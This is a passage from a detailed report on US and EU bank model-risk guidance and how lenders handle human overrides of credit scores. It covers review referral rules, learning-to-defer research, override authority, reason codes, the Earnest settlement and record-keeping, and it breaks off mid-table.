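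The new guidance also retains outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. A record of overrides is still useful for this, because a bank can hardly do the analysis properly without knowing which cases its reviewers changed. The FDIC warned in its credit card manual that overrides can seriously compromise both a model's results and its later validation. Suppose a model predicts that 8 percent of applicants in a low score range will default. Reviewers approve only the safest of them, and 3 percent of those approved default. An analyst who does not know about the overrides might conclude that the model overestimates risk and recalibrate it. The bank would then automatically approve people whom its reviewers would have turned down.

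The third element is ongoing monitoring, which means checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. If it does not, the bank may need to adjust or redevelop it. A sudden rise in overrides can be an early sign of trouble, because reviewers may notice long before any loans default that scores no longer make sense. In 2011 the agencies told banks to analyse overrides as part of monitoring, but banks can now choose whether to do so.

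The new guidance also applies to fewer banks. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to those with more than $30 billion in assets. It may still be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. A small bank that issues credit cards nationwide and relies on a purchased model for most decisions could fit that description. The guidance also drops the rule of thumb that models should be reviewed yearly, and the timing of validation now depends on the model and how the bank uses it.

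The definition of a model is also narrower, and now covers only "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A scorecard fitted to past loans has a statistical basis, so it probably still counts, though a very simple one might not be complex enough. A rule that declines everyone with an income below 20,000 does not count, even if it declines more applicants than the scorecard does. Overrides of such a rule have little to do with model risk, but the applicants it declines may need human review just as much as those a scorecard declines.

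The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. Generative AI produces text or other content, while agentic AI carries out a series of steps towards a goal with limited supervision. The agencies describe both as new and rapidly evolving, and leave each bank to determine suitable controls through its risk management. The guidance still applies to other AI, including a credit-scoring model built with machine learning.

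The guidance can therefore cover some of the tools used on a loan file and not others. It covers the model that produced the score of 628, but not a generative AI tool that the bank might use to summarise the applicant's hospital letter for the reviewer. If the summary left out the dates of the illness, the reviewer could decline her as a result, and validating the scoring model would not reveal the mistake.

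### When supervisors can still act

The April guidance's footnote on violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices could still apply to overrides. Suppose a bank does not record why its reviewers override scores. Under the guidance, an examiner has no grounds to object to that alone. But if the missing record leaves the bank unable to give a declined applicant accurate reasons, the bank may have broken consumer credit law. If branch managers have approved thousands of low-scoring applicants and the losses threaten the bank's capital, the examiner may be able to call the practice unsafe or unsound.

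The OCC and the FDIC have also made it harder for examiners to criticize banks over paperwork. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes new standards for supervisory warnings and enforcement actions, which the agencies said would focus attention on material financial risks instead of process and documentation. A missing override log looks like a documentation problem, so supervisors will probably step in after losses or unfair treatment have become visible, rather than when they first notice that nobody is tracking overrides.

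### Older manuals that still cover overrides

The FDIC's 2007 credit card manual tells examiners to review the number and types of overrides, verify that managers read the override reports and track performance, and determine whether overrides have affected the quality of the bank's loans. *Credit Card Lending*, a set of FDIC examination procedures, directs examiners to use the manual as their main reference when they assess a credit card bank.

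It is unclear how much weight the manual carries after April 2026. Its scoring chapter predates both versions of the model risk guidance, and its approach to documentation fits poorly with the newer supervisory standards. Still, an FDIC-supervised card lender would be sensible to have its override reports ready.

For national banks, the OCC kept more of its lending handbooks than of its model guidance. Its list of rescinded documents does not include *Credit Card Lending* (2021) or *Retail Lending* (2021). Its 2026 handbook on loan portfolios still treats the number of exceptions to lending policy as a sign of whether the policy suits the bank. An approval below the cut-off may be such an exception, so examiners can still ask about overrides as a lending issue, even though they no longer have guidance on them as a model issue.

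### The OCC's November framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), along with a framework for examiners. The framework covers the use of AI in ordinary banking business, including credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. It has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

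According to a footnote, the April guidance's principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, while the framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic AI. The April guidance therefore remains the main reference for a conventional credit-scoring model. The framework matters more if the bank uses an AI agent that collects an applicant's documents, requests a credit report and sends out the decision.

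Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls are one of the sixteen components. The OCC lists this component under both control and oversight because a person can prevent a bad action and can also monitor the system over time. According to Morrison Foerster, the level of human involvement may depend on the potential consequences of the use, the system's autonomy, the volume of work and whether the bank can reverse the result.

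In some cases these factors support the same level of review. A bank can rarely recover a payment wrongly sent to someone under sanctions, so it has good reason to require a person's approval before an agent releases a payment flagged as a possible match. If an agent files incoming documents in the wrong folder, staff can move them, so occasional monitoring is probably enough. In consumer lending the factors often conflict. A decline can have serious consequences for the applicant, but a bank that makes 3,000 decisions a night cannot easily have a person approve each one, so it has to decide which factor matters more.

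Other components affect whether a person can intervene in practice. Before deploying a system, a bank may document its purpose, the actions it can take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. For more autonomous uses, the bank may test how it would detect a failure, stop the system and keep working without it. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. An agent that handles 99.9 percent of loan files correctly still gets 10 in 10,000 wrong, and the harm depends on whether those errors are spelling mistakes or loans paid to the wrong people.

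The framework also includes a method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers and definitions of each tier, both of which the OCC presents as illustrations. The OCC says a bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, the system's power to act, and the degree of human oversight, which matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

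Under the April guidance, a bank could rank the same two systems differently, because complexity adds to a model's risk and software that only follows fixed rules may not count as a model. A bank that uses its list of models as its list of risky systems could therefore miss the simple agent.

Using human oversight to set the tier can understate the risk. If a bank assigns a reviewer to approve an agent's decisions, the use may seem less risky and in need of fewer controls. That makes sense if the reviewer catches errors, but a reviewer who approves everything within seconds could lower the tier just as much without reducing the risk to customers. The same problem does not arise in the same way under the AI Act, because adding a reviewer does not take a credit-scoring system out of the high-risk category. A bank could avoid the problem by first classifying the use as if there were no reviewer,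 and then lowering the tier only for oversight it has tested.

The OCC said that its framework does not set supervisory expectations and that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and they should adapt their work to the importance of each use and the size of the bank. Most of the framework's suggestions are worded with "may" or "could". The OCC also disclosed that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

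Banks will probably still read it closely because, as Morrison Foerster points out, it shows what examiners may consider when they review automated decisions and human oversight.

### Less paperwork or too little direction

Examiners now routinely ask about AI, as Tolomia reported, but they have few written standards to apply. People disagree about whether this is good for banks.

The argument for the new approach is that the old one had become too burdensome for the risk involved. A small bank with one purchased scorecard does not need the validation programme of a global bank. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, which suggests that some had read it that way. The agencies now stress that what works at one bank may be wrong for another. Under the new approach, a lender can spend less time producing reports for examiners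 and more on the models that could cause real losses.

The opposing view is that banks have lost direction when they need it most. The opinion piece in American Banker argues that the April guidance leaves open who is responsible for AI agents, and that the work now falls to every existing department, from legal to internal audit. It asks whether a bank could name the individual accountable for each agent in its critical processes, not just the responsible committee. The OCC's November framework partly addresses this concern about agents by suggesting that banks identify accountable executives and owners for each use. But the framework covers only the OCC's own examiners and is not binding.

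For overrides, the loss of guidance seems the greater concern. The old passages were short, and lenders need much of the information described in them anyway to learn whether their reviewers choose well. Large banks that already keep override reports can continue. A lender setting up its first review team no longer has current interagency guidance to track override results by reason, and it may not realise what it is missing until it tries to validate the model. It can still use the 1997 formulas, which work as well as they did before the OCC rescinded them.

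The savings may also be smaller than they look, because the agencies have relaxed their expectations about documents but the bank's duties to its customers have not changed. If an applicant complains that a reviewer treated her unfairly, the bank will need to show what the reviewer knew and why they decided as they did. It can't reconstruct that a year later if the file records only a score and the outcome.

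More guidance could follow. In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk, and in particular on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request would collect comments from banks and the public but would not itself set standards. The OCC also expects to update its examiner framework regularly as the technology changes. Banks may soon have to revise override controls designed around the current wording, so it is safer to design them around what reviewers need to do.

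## Deciding which credit decisions a person reviews

A lender has to choose which applications a person reviews. It could refer every application, or only those scoring near the cut-off. It could also select applications by loan amount or unusual data, refer all declines, draw a random sample, or refer nothing and only monitor the system. Most lenders will need a mixture of these methods, because lenders and applicants want reviews for different reasons.

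### What a review is worth to the bank

A review is worthwhile when the expected gain from the reviewer's information exceeds the cost of getting it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the same rule for consulting an expert on any prediction, with the reduction in expected loss as the gain and the expert's fee as the cost.

Suppose a good loan earns the bank €600 and a bad one loses €5,400. Nine good loans then pay for one bad one, so the bank breaks even when 10 percent of borrowers default. Suppose also that reviewers catch half of the bad loans and wrongly reject a tenth of the good ones.

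Among 100 applicants with a default risk of 10 percent, 90 would repay and 10 would not. The reviewers approve 81 of the 90 and 5 of the 10. The bank earns €48,600 on the loans that are repaid and loses €27,000 on those that default, which leaves €216 per applicant. Without review, it would make nothing on average, whether it approved or declined all 100.

When the risk of a bad loan is 2 percent, review loses money because bad loans are too rare. Among 1,000 applicants, the reviewers catch 10 of the 20 bad loans and save €54,000, but they also reject 98 good applicants who would have earned the bank €58,800. The bank loses about €5 per application, before counting the reviewers' pay.

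At a 30 percent default rate, the reviewers would approve 63 good applicants and 15 bad ones out of every 100, and the bank would lose €432 per application. The bank would do better to decline everyone, so review adds nothing. The reviewers would have to catch more than three-quarters of the bad loans before their approvals made money.

| Default risk | Best automatic decision | Profit per application without review | Profit if the bank follows the reviewer | Value of review before its cost |
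|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Approve | €480 | €475 | −€5 |
| 10% | Either | €0 | €216 | €216 |
| 30% | Decline | €0 | −€432 | None |

At a default risk of p, review is worth 2,700p − 60(1 − p) euros more than automatic approval and 540(1 − p) − 2,700p euros more than automatic decline, before the cost of the review. It is worthwhile only if both amounts exceed that cost. If review were free, this would hold for default risks between about 2.2 and 16.7 percent. A 15-minute review at €40 an hour costs €10, which narrows the range only slightly. If the applicant with 628 points has a default risk of 12 percent, reviewing her file is worth about €151 more than declining it automatically, before the €10 cost.

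Reviewers' skill matters much more than their pay. If they catch only 30 percent of bad loans, the gain at the break-even point falls by half, to €108. If they reject good and bad applicants equally often, their reviews never add value.

The calculation also requires calibrated predictions, meaning that about 10 in 100 borrowers with a predicted risk of 10 percent default. In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained a model on 1.1 million loans from the US online lender Lending Club and tested it on loans from 2018. Its raw predictions missed the actual default rates by 29 percentage points on average, and recalibration reduced the error to about 6 points. An error of 29 points could make a borderline applicant look like a clear decline. Even 6 points is a large error when review is worthwhile only for predicted risks between 2 and 17 percent.

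Even reviewers with useful information can misuse it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that when people overlook how much their information overlaps with the model's, a good enough model does better alone. A reviewer makes this mistake by treating missed payments as a further reason to decline when those payments have already lowered the score. People who correctly identify what is new in their own information always add something.

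*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, offers similar evidence. The agency gave its algorithm only past history and left current concerns to its workers, which may have helped the two complement each other. Similarly, a credit reviewer who can read a hospital letter or call an employer is more useful than one who only rereads the credit report.

### What each option catches and misses

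One option is to refer every application to a person. In Tiwari's prototype, software collects the predicted risk, the reasons for it and the relevant lending policy, and a person decides. Given one borrower who defaults and one who repays, the model ranks the defaulter as riskier only 71 percent of the time, which leaves room for human judgement. But Tiwari tested only the software's components and did not test whether reviewers improved on its predictions. Reviewing 3,000 applications a night at 15 minutes each would take 750 hours, and many of those reviews would be of safe applicants and would lose money.

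Reviewing cases in a band around the cut-off concentrates reviewers where they are most useful, according to the calculation. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a similar approach in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true after seeing an estimate from the AI model GPT-4o. When people decided every case, they were right 72.3 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent for the AI alone. Accuracy rose to 74.9 percent when people decided only the cases where the AI estimated a 33 to 69 percent chance that the statement was true, and the AI decided the rest. People did worse than the AI on the cases where it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own information too much.

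Better models leave fewer cases worth sending to people. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026. The share of statements worth sending to people fell from 45.5 to 13.9 percent, and the gain over full automation fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Lending may differ, since the participants were amateurs and a model can look up facts but not whether someone will repay. A loan officer with documents that the model isn't given could keep an advantage for longer.

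If reviewers see only the cases that score within a band, they will miss wrong scores that fall far outside it. For example, if a missing card limit lowers a customer's score to far below the band, no reviewer will see her file.

A bank can also put the review band in the wrong place. Some systems refer the cases the model is least certain about. By a common measure, uncertainty is highest at a predicted risk of 50 percent, so these systems would refer an applicant with a 30 percent risk before one with a 10 percent risk. In the example, however, review is worth €216 at 10 percent and nothing at 30 percent.

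Referral by uncertainty can treat groups unequally too. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem under UK law, with consumer credit as a case study. Models tend to be less certain about groups that are under-represented in lending data. Applicants from those groups go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get, even when they are as creditworthy as others. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful indirect discrimination unless the lender can justify it. They analyse a hypothetical model and don't measure the effect at a real lender, but a bank can measure it by comparing referral rates and waiting times across groups.

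Referring large loans makes sense because the gain from a review grows with the loan, while the reviewer's time may not. If the loan is five times as large and profit and loss grow in proportion, a review at 10 percent risk is worth €1,080. But at 2 percent risk, the loss from review also grows fivefold, to €24, so size alone is a poor reason to refer a very safe application unless the reviewer gets enough time to make fewer mistakes. Loan size is also a poor measure of what the applicant stands to lose, since someone who needs €1,000 to repair the car they drive to work may suffer more from a refusal than someone who wants €20,000 for a kitchen.

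Rules for unusual data can catch some of the confident mistakes that a band misses. A bank might refer an application if the stated income doesn't match the bank statements, or if the credit report may combine the records of two people with the same name. These rules only find problems that staff thought of in advance. If they are too broad, they may refer nearly every recent immigrant or self-employed applicant, which brings back the unequal delays.

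Reviewing all declines has a long history in American mortgage lending. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Give denied loans a second look* (1994), regulators expected banks to start reviewing applications a second time if they failed initial underwriting, as part of a new approach to fair lending. One argument for the practice is that a lender never finds out whether the people it declined would have repaid.

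A credit model trained on approved applicants cannot easily show whether rejections were right, because it may repeat the mistakes of the people who approved those applicants. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, ran 264 rejected applicants through the existing model, which rated none of them low risk. For the same reason, this is weak evidence that the rejections were right.

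Second reviews take a lot of time, and reviewers who are too lenient will approve loans that lose money. One contributor to the BankersOnline forum thread *re second review of denied loans* suggested checking every denial for consistency with comparable decisions, but closely reviewing only the marginal ones. This saves time, but sending a band of scores near the cutoff to a reviewer would have caught most marginal denials anyway. Reviewing only denials also misses wrong approvals, some of which leave borrowers with debts they cannot pay.

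Any rule that selects cases for review by score or type can miss errors in the cases it leaves out, and reviewing a random sample of those cases helps to find them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that find out whether they were right only in the cases they refer. A bank that never reviews its automatic declines is in much the same position. If 3 percent of those declines rest on wrong data, a random sample of 200 should include about six of them. If only one in a thousand does, there is an 82 percent chance that the sample includes none. Sampling also protects very few applicants, since a bank that declines 3,000 applications a night declines about 90,000 a month.

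Monitoring decisions without referring any to a person costs the least. It suits approvals of very safe applicants, because they get what they asked for and reviewing them would lose money. It is a weak safeguard for declines, because a pattern becomes visible only after people have been refused, and the overall decline rate can look normal even when a data fault has affected 40 of them.

### A second rule, based on harm to the applicant

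A bank that refers cases for human review only when doing so raises profit will refer few clear declines. Yet about 70 of every 100 applicants with a 30 percent risk of default would have repaid. The profit calculation counts each wrongly declined borrower as €600 in lost earnings but leaves out the harm to that person, who may have to go without the loan or pay much more for it elsewhere. The bank therefore needs a second referral rule based on harm to the applicant, which Article 14 of the AI Act also aims to limit.

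Kandikatla and Radeljić classify uses of AI by their effect on people's well-being, safety and legal obligations, then assess the risk and match human involvement to it. In their framework, uses with high or medium risk, such as bank loan approval, need a person in the loop. But the framework classifies whole uses rather than individual decisions, so a bank can't use it to choose which of its 90,000 monthly declines to refer for human review.

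When choosing individual cases for human review, a bank can consider how badly a refusal would hurt the applicant and whether a reviewer is likely to find a mistake. It might send a clear decline to a reviewer if the loan is for an essential need and the file contains a disputed debt or a missing card limit. It can also include applicants who ask for a review.

The lender doesn't have to lose money on these reviews. If a reviewer corrects the card limit and the predicted risk falls from 30 to 8 percent, approval becomes profitable, with an expected gain of €120. If the data were right, the decline stands. The reviewer is checking facts, which is easier than guessing which 70 of 100 risky applicants will repay.

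### How many cases the reviewers can handle

If a bank refers 800 applications a month for review and each takes 15 minutes, it needs 200 hours of reviewers' time. If referrals double and the staff stays the same, each case gets seven and a half minutes. The time for judgement falls by more than half, because opening the file and recording the decision still take as long as before. If those tasks take five minutes, the reviewer has two and a half minutes to consider the case instead of ten.

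The extra reviews may not increase the bank's total gain. Suppose all the cases are at break-even risk and reviewers, because they are hurried, catch 30 percent of bad loans instead of 50 percent. The bank used to gain €216 on each of 800 cases, or €172,800. It now gains €108 on each of 1,600 cases, which is the same total.

Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, studied a bank that in March 2016 received 95,041 requests from business customers to change their loan terms. The bank's system automatically decided 64,950 straightforward requests, and credit officers decided nearly all the rest. The 30 full-time officers each averaged 46 cases a day, or about ten minutes per case in an eight-hour day.

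The officers approved fewer requests around midday and after 5 p.m. than before 11 a.m. For a typical request, the approval rate was 36 percent early in the day and about 4 percentage points lower between 1 and 2 p.m. Baer and Schnall estimated that approving requests at the early-morning rate all day would have brought in another $509,023 from that month's requests.

The pattern fits tiredness, which may push people towards the easier decision, in this case rejection. But the bank's records did not show when officers took breaks. The dollar figure also assumes that approving a request made repayment more likely, whereas officers may have approved the customers who were already more likely to pay. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes a similar pattern in a study of 386,924 forecasts by stock analysts. As analysts issued more forecasts in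 a day, their forecasts became less accurate and they relied more on shortcuts such as following other analysts.

A bank that wants to keep 15 minutes per case can hire more reviewers, let a queue build up or refer fewer cases. If 1,600 cases are referred each month and reviewers have time for 800, the queue grows by 800 cases a month. If the bank instead reviews only cases worth at least €100, the range in the example narrows from 2.2–16.7 percent to 5.8–13.6 percent.

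Under the rule Saketos and colleagues work out, a system refers a case to a person only if the expected loss from its own error outweighs the burden of adding the case to the queue, including the delay to later cases. As the backlog grows, it refers only the cases it is more likely to get wrong. In their tests on maths and medical questions, taking the queue into account helped when reviewers fell behind and made no difference when they kept up. The drawback for a lender is that an applicant who would get a review when the queue is short might be declined automatically when it is long.

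If the bank ranks all cases by profit, referrals based on harm will always come last. It can avoid this by reserving review time for them. Of 800 monthly referrals, it might take 600 from the band, 120 from clear declines with signs of error, and 80 at random. When volume rises, it can narrow the band and still review the other 200.

### Systems that learn when to defer to a person

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from past cases when to leave a decision to a person. An older method, from 1970, refers a case when the model is unsure, without considering whether the person would do better. Learning to defer also considers the person's errors and the cost of asking, as *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) explains. If the model and the reviewers are equally poor at judging self-employed applicants, the older method refers them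 anyway. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) notes that earlier research had already shown that thresholds on the model's confidence are suboptimal.

Most of this research assumes that reviewers' accuracy is constant and known to the system. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), researchers typically derive the referral rule from a fixed set of past decisions. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis does not cover changes in experts' behaviour or limits on their availability. Saketos and colleagues model limited availability but assume that experts are always right, so their model does not account for mistakes reviewers make when rushed.

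*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that a reviewer's accuracy stays constant. It models a person who becomes more accurate while warming up and then less accurate with each case. The system tracks the person's workload and keeps the share of cases referred to them within set limits. It consistently beat existing methods at classifying images, but the tired people were simulated.

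In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) let the system learn from whether the person's recent answers were right. In an image-classification test with simulated experts, this raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over a system that ignored changes in the experts' performance over time. The gains were similar with recorded answers from three real people, although the smallest may have been due to chance. Mou and colleagues also point out that a system that rarely refers cases cannot detect when a tired person has recovered, so it should occasionally refer some to check.

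None of these systems was tested on lending. The right label for an image can be available at once, but a bank may wait many months to learn whether an approval was right. By then the reviewer may have become more experienced or moved to another job. A bank is better off starting with fixed referral rules and revising them as it learns how its overrides turn out. It should also refer a few cases at random, including some that its rules would otherwise leave to the system.

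## Writing the override rules: authority, permitted reasons, records and the power to stop the system

A written override policy specifies which results a reviewer may change and on what grounds, what to record, and who may switch off the whole system when a problem affects more than one file. A lender with such a policy can still lose control of its overrides if staff ignore it. Massachusetts alleged that this happened at one lender, in a case it settled in 2025.

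### The Earnest settlement

Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans, used models to score applicants and recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate. In July 2025 the company agreed to pay $2.5 million and change its practices (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation.

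According to the settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any departure from the model's recommendation, but in practice, until 2018, individual underwriters (the staff who assess applications) could override the model on both approval and price. A five-page appendix listed factors for them to consider but did not explain how to weigh them. No written policy explained how to make exceptions to the model's recommendations, and there was no established way to record them.

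In the state's example, an underwriter could offer a discount to an applicant with a job at a top law firm even if the score called for a higher rate. The state alleged that some applicants with similar finances got different results, and that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to replicate the underwriters' decisions. If so, the inconsistency could have continued even after the underwriters' discretion ended.

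The settlement allows Earnest to keep using human judgement. Where it does, it must train underwriters in fair lending law, check their decisions every year, and keep records of each decision for at least four years. It must also have controls to ensure that overrides of scores and prices do not break anti-discrimination or consumer protection law. Earnest can decide what those controls are, and the settlement does not limit override amounts or list permitted reasons.

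### Who may override, and up to what amount

American guidance on lending authority is more current than the guidance on overrides. In June 2026, two months after the 1997 bulletin on scoring was withdrawn, the OCC's *Credit Risk* (2026) announced a revised lending handbook. In it, the OCC compares several ways to assign authority. One person can decide quickly and is clearly accountable, but may lack the knowledge or ethics the job needs. A committee shares knowledge but works slowly and makes it less clear who is accountable. A laddered arrangement sends larger or riskier loans to more senior people. The OCC does not recommend one approach over another.

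A ladder suits consumer loans, because most overrides are small and a few are not. The bank with a cut-off of 640 and a review band from 620 to 659 might use this one:

| Override | Who may decide |
|---|---|
| Approve a score of 620 to 639, up to €10,000 | Any trained reviewer |
| Approve a score of 620 to 639, €10,001 to €25,000 | A senior reviewer |
| Approve a score below 620, up to €25,000 | A senior credit officer |
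| Approve any score below 640, over €25,000 | The credit committee |
| Decline a score of 640 or more, any amount | A reviewer, if a second reviewer agrees |

The limits should apply to everything the customer would owe the bank. Otherwise a reviewer could lend €18,000 by approving two loans of €9,000.

Amount limits protect the bank's money but do little for applicants, so the last row ignores the amount. By contrast, the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on PD and LGD estimation* (2017) tell banks to limit overrides that lower the estimated risk, but not those that raise it. The guidelines cover the internal models that some banks use to calculate how much capital they need. The rule makes sense for capital, because overstating risk leaves the bank with a larger cushion. In lending, overstating risk can lead a lender to refuse someone a loan, so a lender that copied the rule would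 put no limit on the overrides that can harm applicants.

### Permitted reasons and the evidence for them

Article 172(3) of the EU capital rules, as quoted in a bank's question to the EBA, requires banks to document the situations in which people may override a rating. The Central Bank of Bahrain (2008) also wants banks to set out how, and to what extent, staff may override ratings based on expert judgement. Under the EBA guidelines, banks should also give staff a predefined list of justifications to choose from wherever possible.

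A short list for unsecured personal loans could look like this:

| Code | Reason | Evidence the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A one-off event caused past missed payments and is over | A document that dates the event, and 12 months of punctual payments since |
| L2 | Regular payments that the score leaves out, such as rent | 12 months of bank statements |
| L3 | Income or savings that the score leaves out | Payslips, a signed contract or an account statement |
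| L4 | A special lending programme that management has approved | The programme's name, and proof that the applicant qualifies |
| H1 | Loss of income since the application | Confirmation from the applicant or employer, with a date |
| H2 | A debt missing from the credit report | A loan agreement or bank statement |
| H3 | Documents that contradict the application | Both documents, and the applicant's explanation |

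The L codes are for low-side overrides and the H codes for high-side ones. The wording must be specific enough that two reviewers would apply it the same way. The OCC handbook contrasts a policy that requires a "reasonable" operating history from a business with one that requires a set number of profitable years. Similarly, "12 months with the same employer" is more specific than "stable employment". But too much detail makes exceptions routine, which hides the trends that matter.

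The evidence column excludes a borrower's expectations. Anaptyss' *SR 11-7 Compliance* illustrates overrides with a loan officer who raises a credit line because the borrower expects an inheritance. Under L3, the officer would have to wait until the inheritance was in an account.

There is also no reason code for instinct. The 1997 bulletin accepted that banks might allow "gut feeling" overrides and told them to track the results. Under a stricter policy, a reviewer who has a hunch that something is wrong with an application can only look for evidence, for example by asking for another document. If the document is in order, the system's result stands.

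Asking for documents can create unfairness. The OCC warned in 1997 that illegal discrimination can occur when staff help one applicant improve an application but don't help another. If the reviewer asked the applicant with 628 points why she had missed payments, but didn't ask others with similar records, only she would have had the chance to produce a hospital letter. The policy can require reviewers to ask everyone whose file shows the same problem the same questions.

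### Why "other" and "management discretion" defeat later analysis

Suppose reviewers approve 200 applicants below the cut-off and choose "other" as the reason each time. Two of the 100 applicants with documented rent payments default, compared with 14 of the 100 whom reviewers approved on instinct. The overall default rate is 8 percent, as the model predicted, so the overrides seem to have achieved nothing. The bank can't see the difference between the two groups in its records because both have the same code.

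Another problem with the code "management discretion" is that it shows who had the power to decide but not why they used it. A branch manager could use the same code for a customer with large savings and for a friend.

Deleting "other" does not solve the problem alone. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's staff had to pick reasons for a decline from a drop-down menu that lacked many of the real ones, and that they picked another when the true reason was missing, so some applicants received inaccurate explanations. A false reason is worse than a vague one because people analysing the data later won't know to distrust it.

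One solution is to add a code for "unlisted reason" and make it deliberately inconvenient to use. The reviewer has to explain the reason in writing, attach the evidence and get a second person's agreement. Each month someone reads these cases and either adds a new code or tells reviewers that the reason is not acceptable. If unlisted cases exceed, say, 5 percent of overrides, the list of codes needs revising.

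### When a second person must agree

A second person should approve high-side overrides, overrides for unlisted reasons, and overrides where the reviewer knows the applicant or the loan also breaks a lending rule. That person should gain nothing from the loan. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), which contains the EU's capital rules, requires an independent party that does not directly benefit from the lending decision to complete or approve ratings of companies, banks and governments. This requirement does not cover consumer loans, but a sales manager with a lending target has the same conflict of interest there.

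*Input and Output Overrides*, a section of the United Arab Emirates central bank's model standards, goes further and applies to every type of model. Staff must document and justify each override and get approval at the right level. The risk management function must review any override made by a business line before it takes effect. The standards also require limits on the frequency and size of overrides, and a bank must recalibrate or replace a model if staff frequently and materially change its results.

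Prior review by risk management would catch bad overrides before the bank pays out. For small consumer loans, this review could cost more than it saves. It also makes overriding harder than agreeing, and a reviewer with a queue of files may start to agree with the system to avoid the extra step. A consumer lender outside the UAE could keep prior approval for the cases above and have risk management check a sample of the rest each week.

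### What reviewers may never consider

US credit law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. Lenders also may not penalise applicants for receiving public assistance or for using their consumer credit rights in good faith. For home loans, US law also forbids discrimination by disability and family status. An EU lender needs its own list of prohibited grounds, drawn from EU and national discrimination law.

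The ban on using age has exceptions. A reviewer may use age to interpret another fact, such as whether a short work history is unusual, and may favour an applicant aged 62 or older. Using a close substitute for a forbidden characteristic is also risky. The OCC's 1997 example was a separate scorecard for people whose main language is Spanish, most of whom are likely to be of Hispanic origin. A reviewer who treats an applicant's accent or surname as a warning sign takes a similar risk.

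According to the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), a bank may not refuse credit because a credit report carries a fraud alert or a notice of active military duty, and must verify the person's identity instead. Prescreened card offers, which a bank sends to people it has selected from credit bureau data, also restrict high-side overrides. If the bank set a cut-off of 700 in advance and a customer's score falls from 780 to 704 before she accepts, the bank still has to give her the card, even if a reviewer finds the fall worrying.

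The policy should also exclude the bank's commercial goals as a reason for an override. Under the UAE standards, a bank must not ignore an approved model's output because it falls short of commercial expectations, which would rule out low-side overrides made to meet a quarterly sales target. Under its settlement, Earnest may no longer use a school's rank or the average default rate of its former students in its models or processes, or ask applicants for access to their social media accounts.

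### Overrides, policy exceptions and data corrections

Three different events can turn a decline into an approval, and a bank that logs them all as overrides will misread its figures. Suppose the bank's lending policy caps debt payments at 40 percent of income.

Approving the applicant with 628 points is only an override, because she spends 31 percent of her income on debt, within the 40 percent limit.

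A policy exception departs from a lending rule. An applicant with a score of 700 who spends 45 percent of his income on debt meets the score cutoff but breaks the rule limiting debt payments. Approving him is a policy exception, and it is also an override only if the system had declined him. The OCC handbook counts credit-score exceptions among exceptions to lending standards, so a bank whose policy also sets a minimum score would have to record the woman's loan as both an override and a policy exception. The person who approves it needs authority to grant both.

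A data correction is not an override, because it changes a fact that the system used. For example, if a credit report lacks a card limit, the bank should enter the correct figure and run the system again. If the correction raises the score from 628 to 671, the system then recommends approval itself.

The EBA treats corrections as overrides of the model's inputs and tells banks to limit those that lower the risk estimate. Otherwise, a reviewer who lacked the authority to approve a score of 628 could "correct" the applicant's income until the score reached 640. A lender can keep corrections as a separate category and still prevent this by requiring a document for each one, preserving the old value and having a second person check any correction that moves a score across the cut-off.

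The distinction also matters when the bank updates its model. The EBA says that if the new version still uses the same fact, the bank should calibrate the new version with the changed value. A corrected card limit therefore remains useful long after the decision, but an override of the old model's result may not fit the new model's grades.

### The record for each case

The record should let someone who was not there work out what the reviewer saw and why they decided as they did. Anaptyss suggests logging the model version, the original and changed results, a reason code with an explanation, the people involved, the times and the eventual outcome. Its list leaves out the inputs. The Earnest settlement requires Earnest to keep them for each application, along with the model's prediction, how Earnest used it, the decision, the price and the loan's repayment history.

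A complete record for the loan applicant might read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
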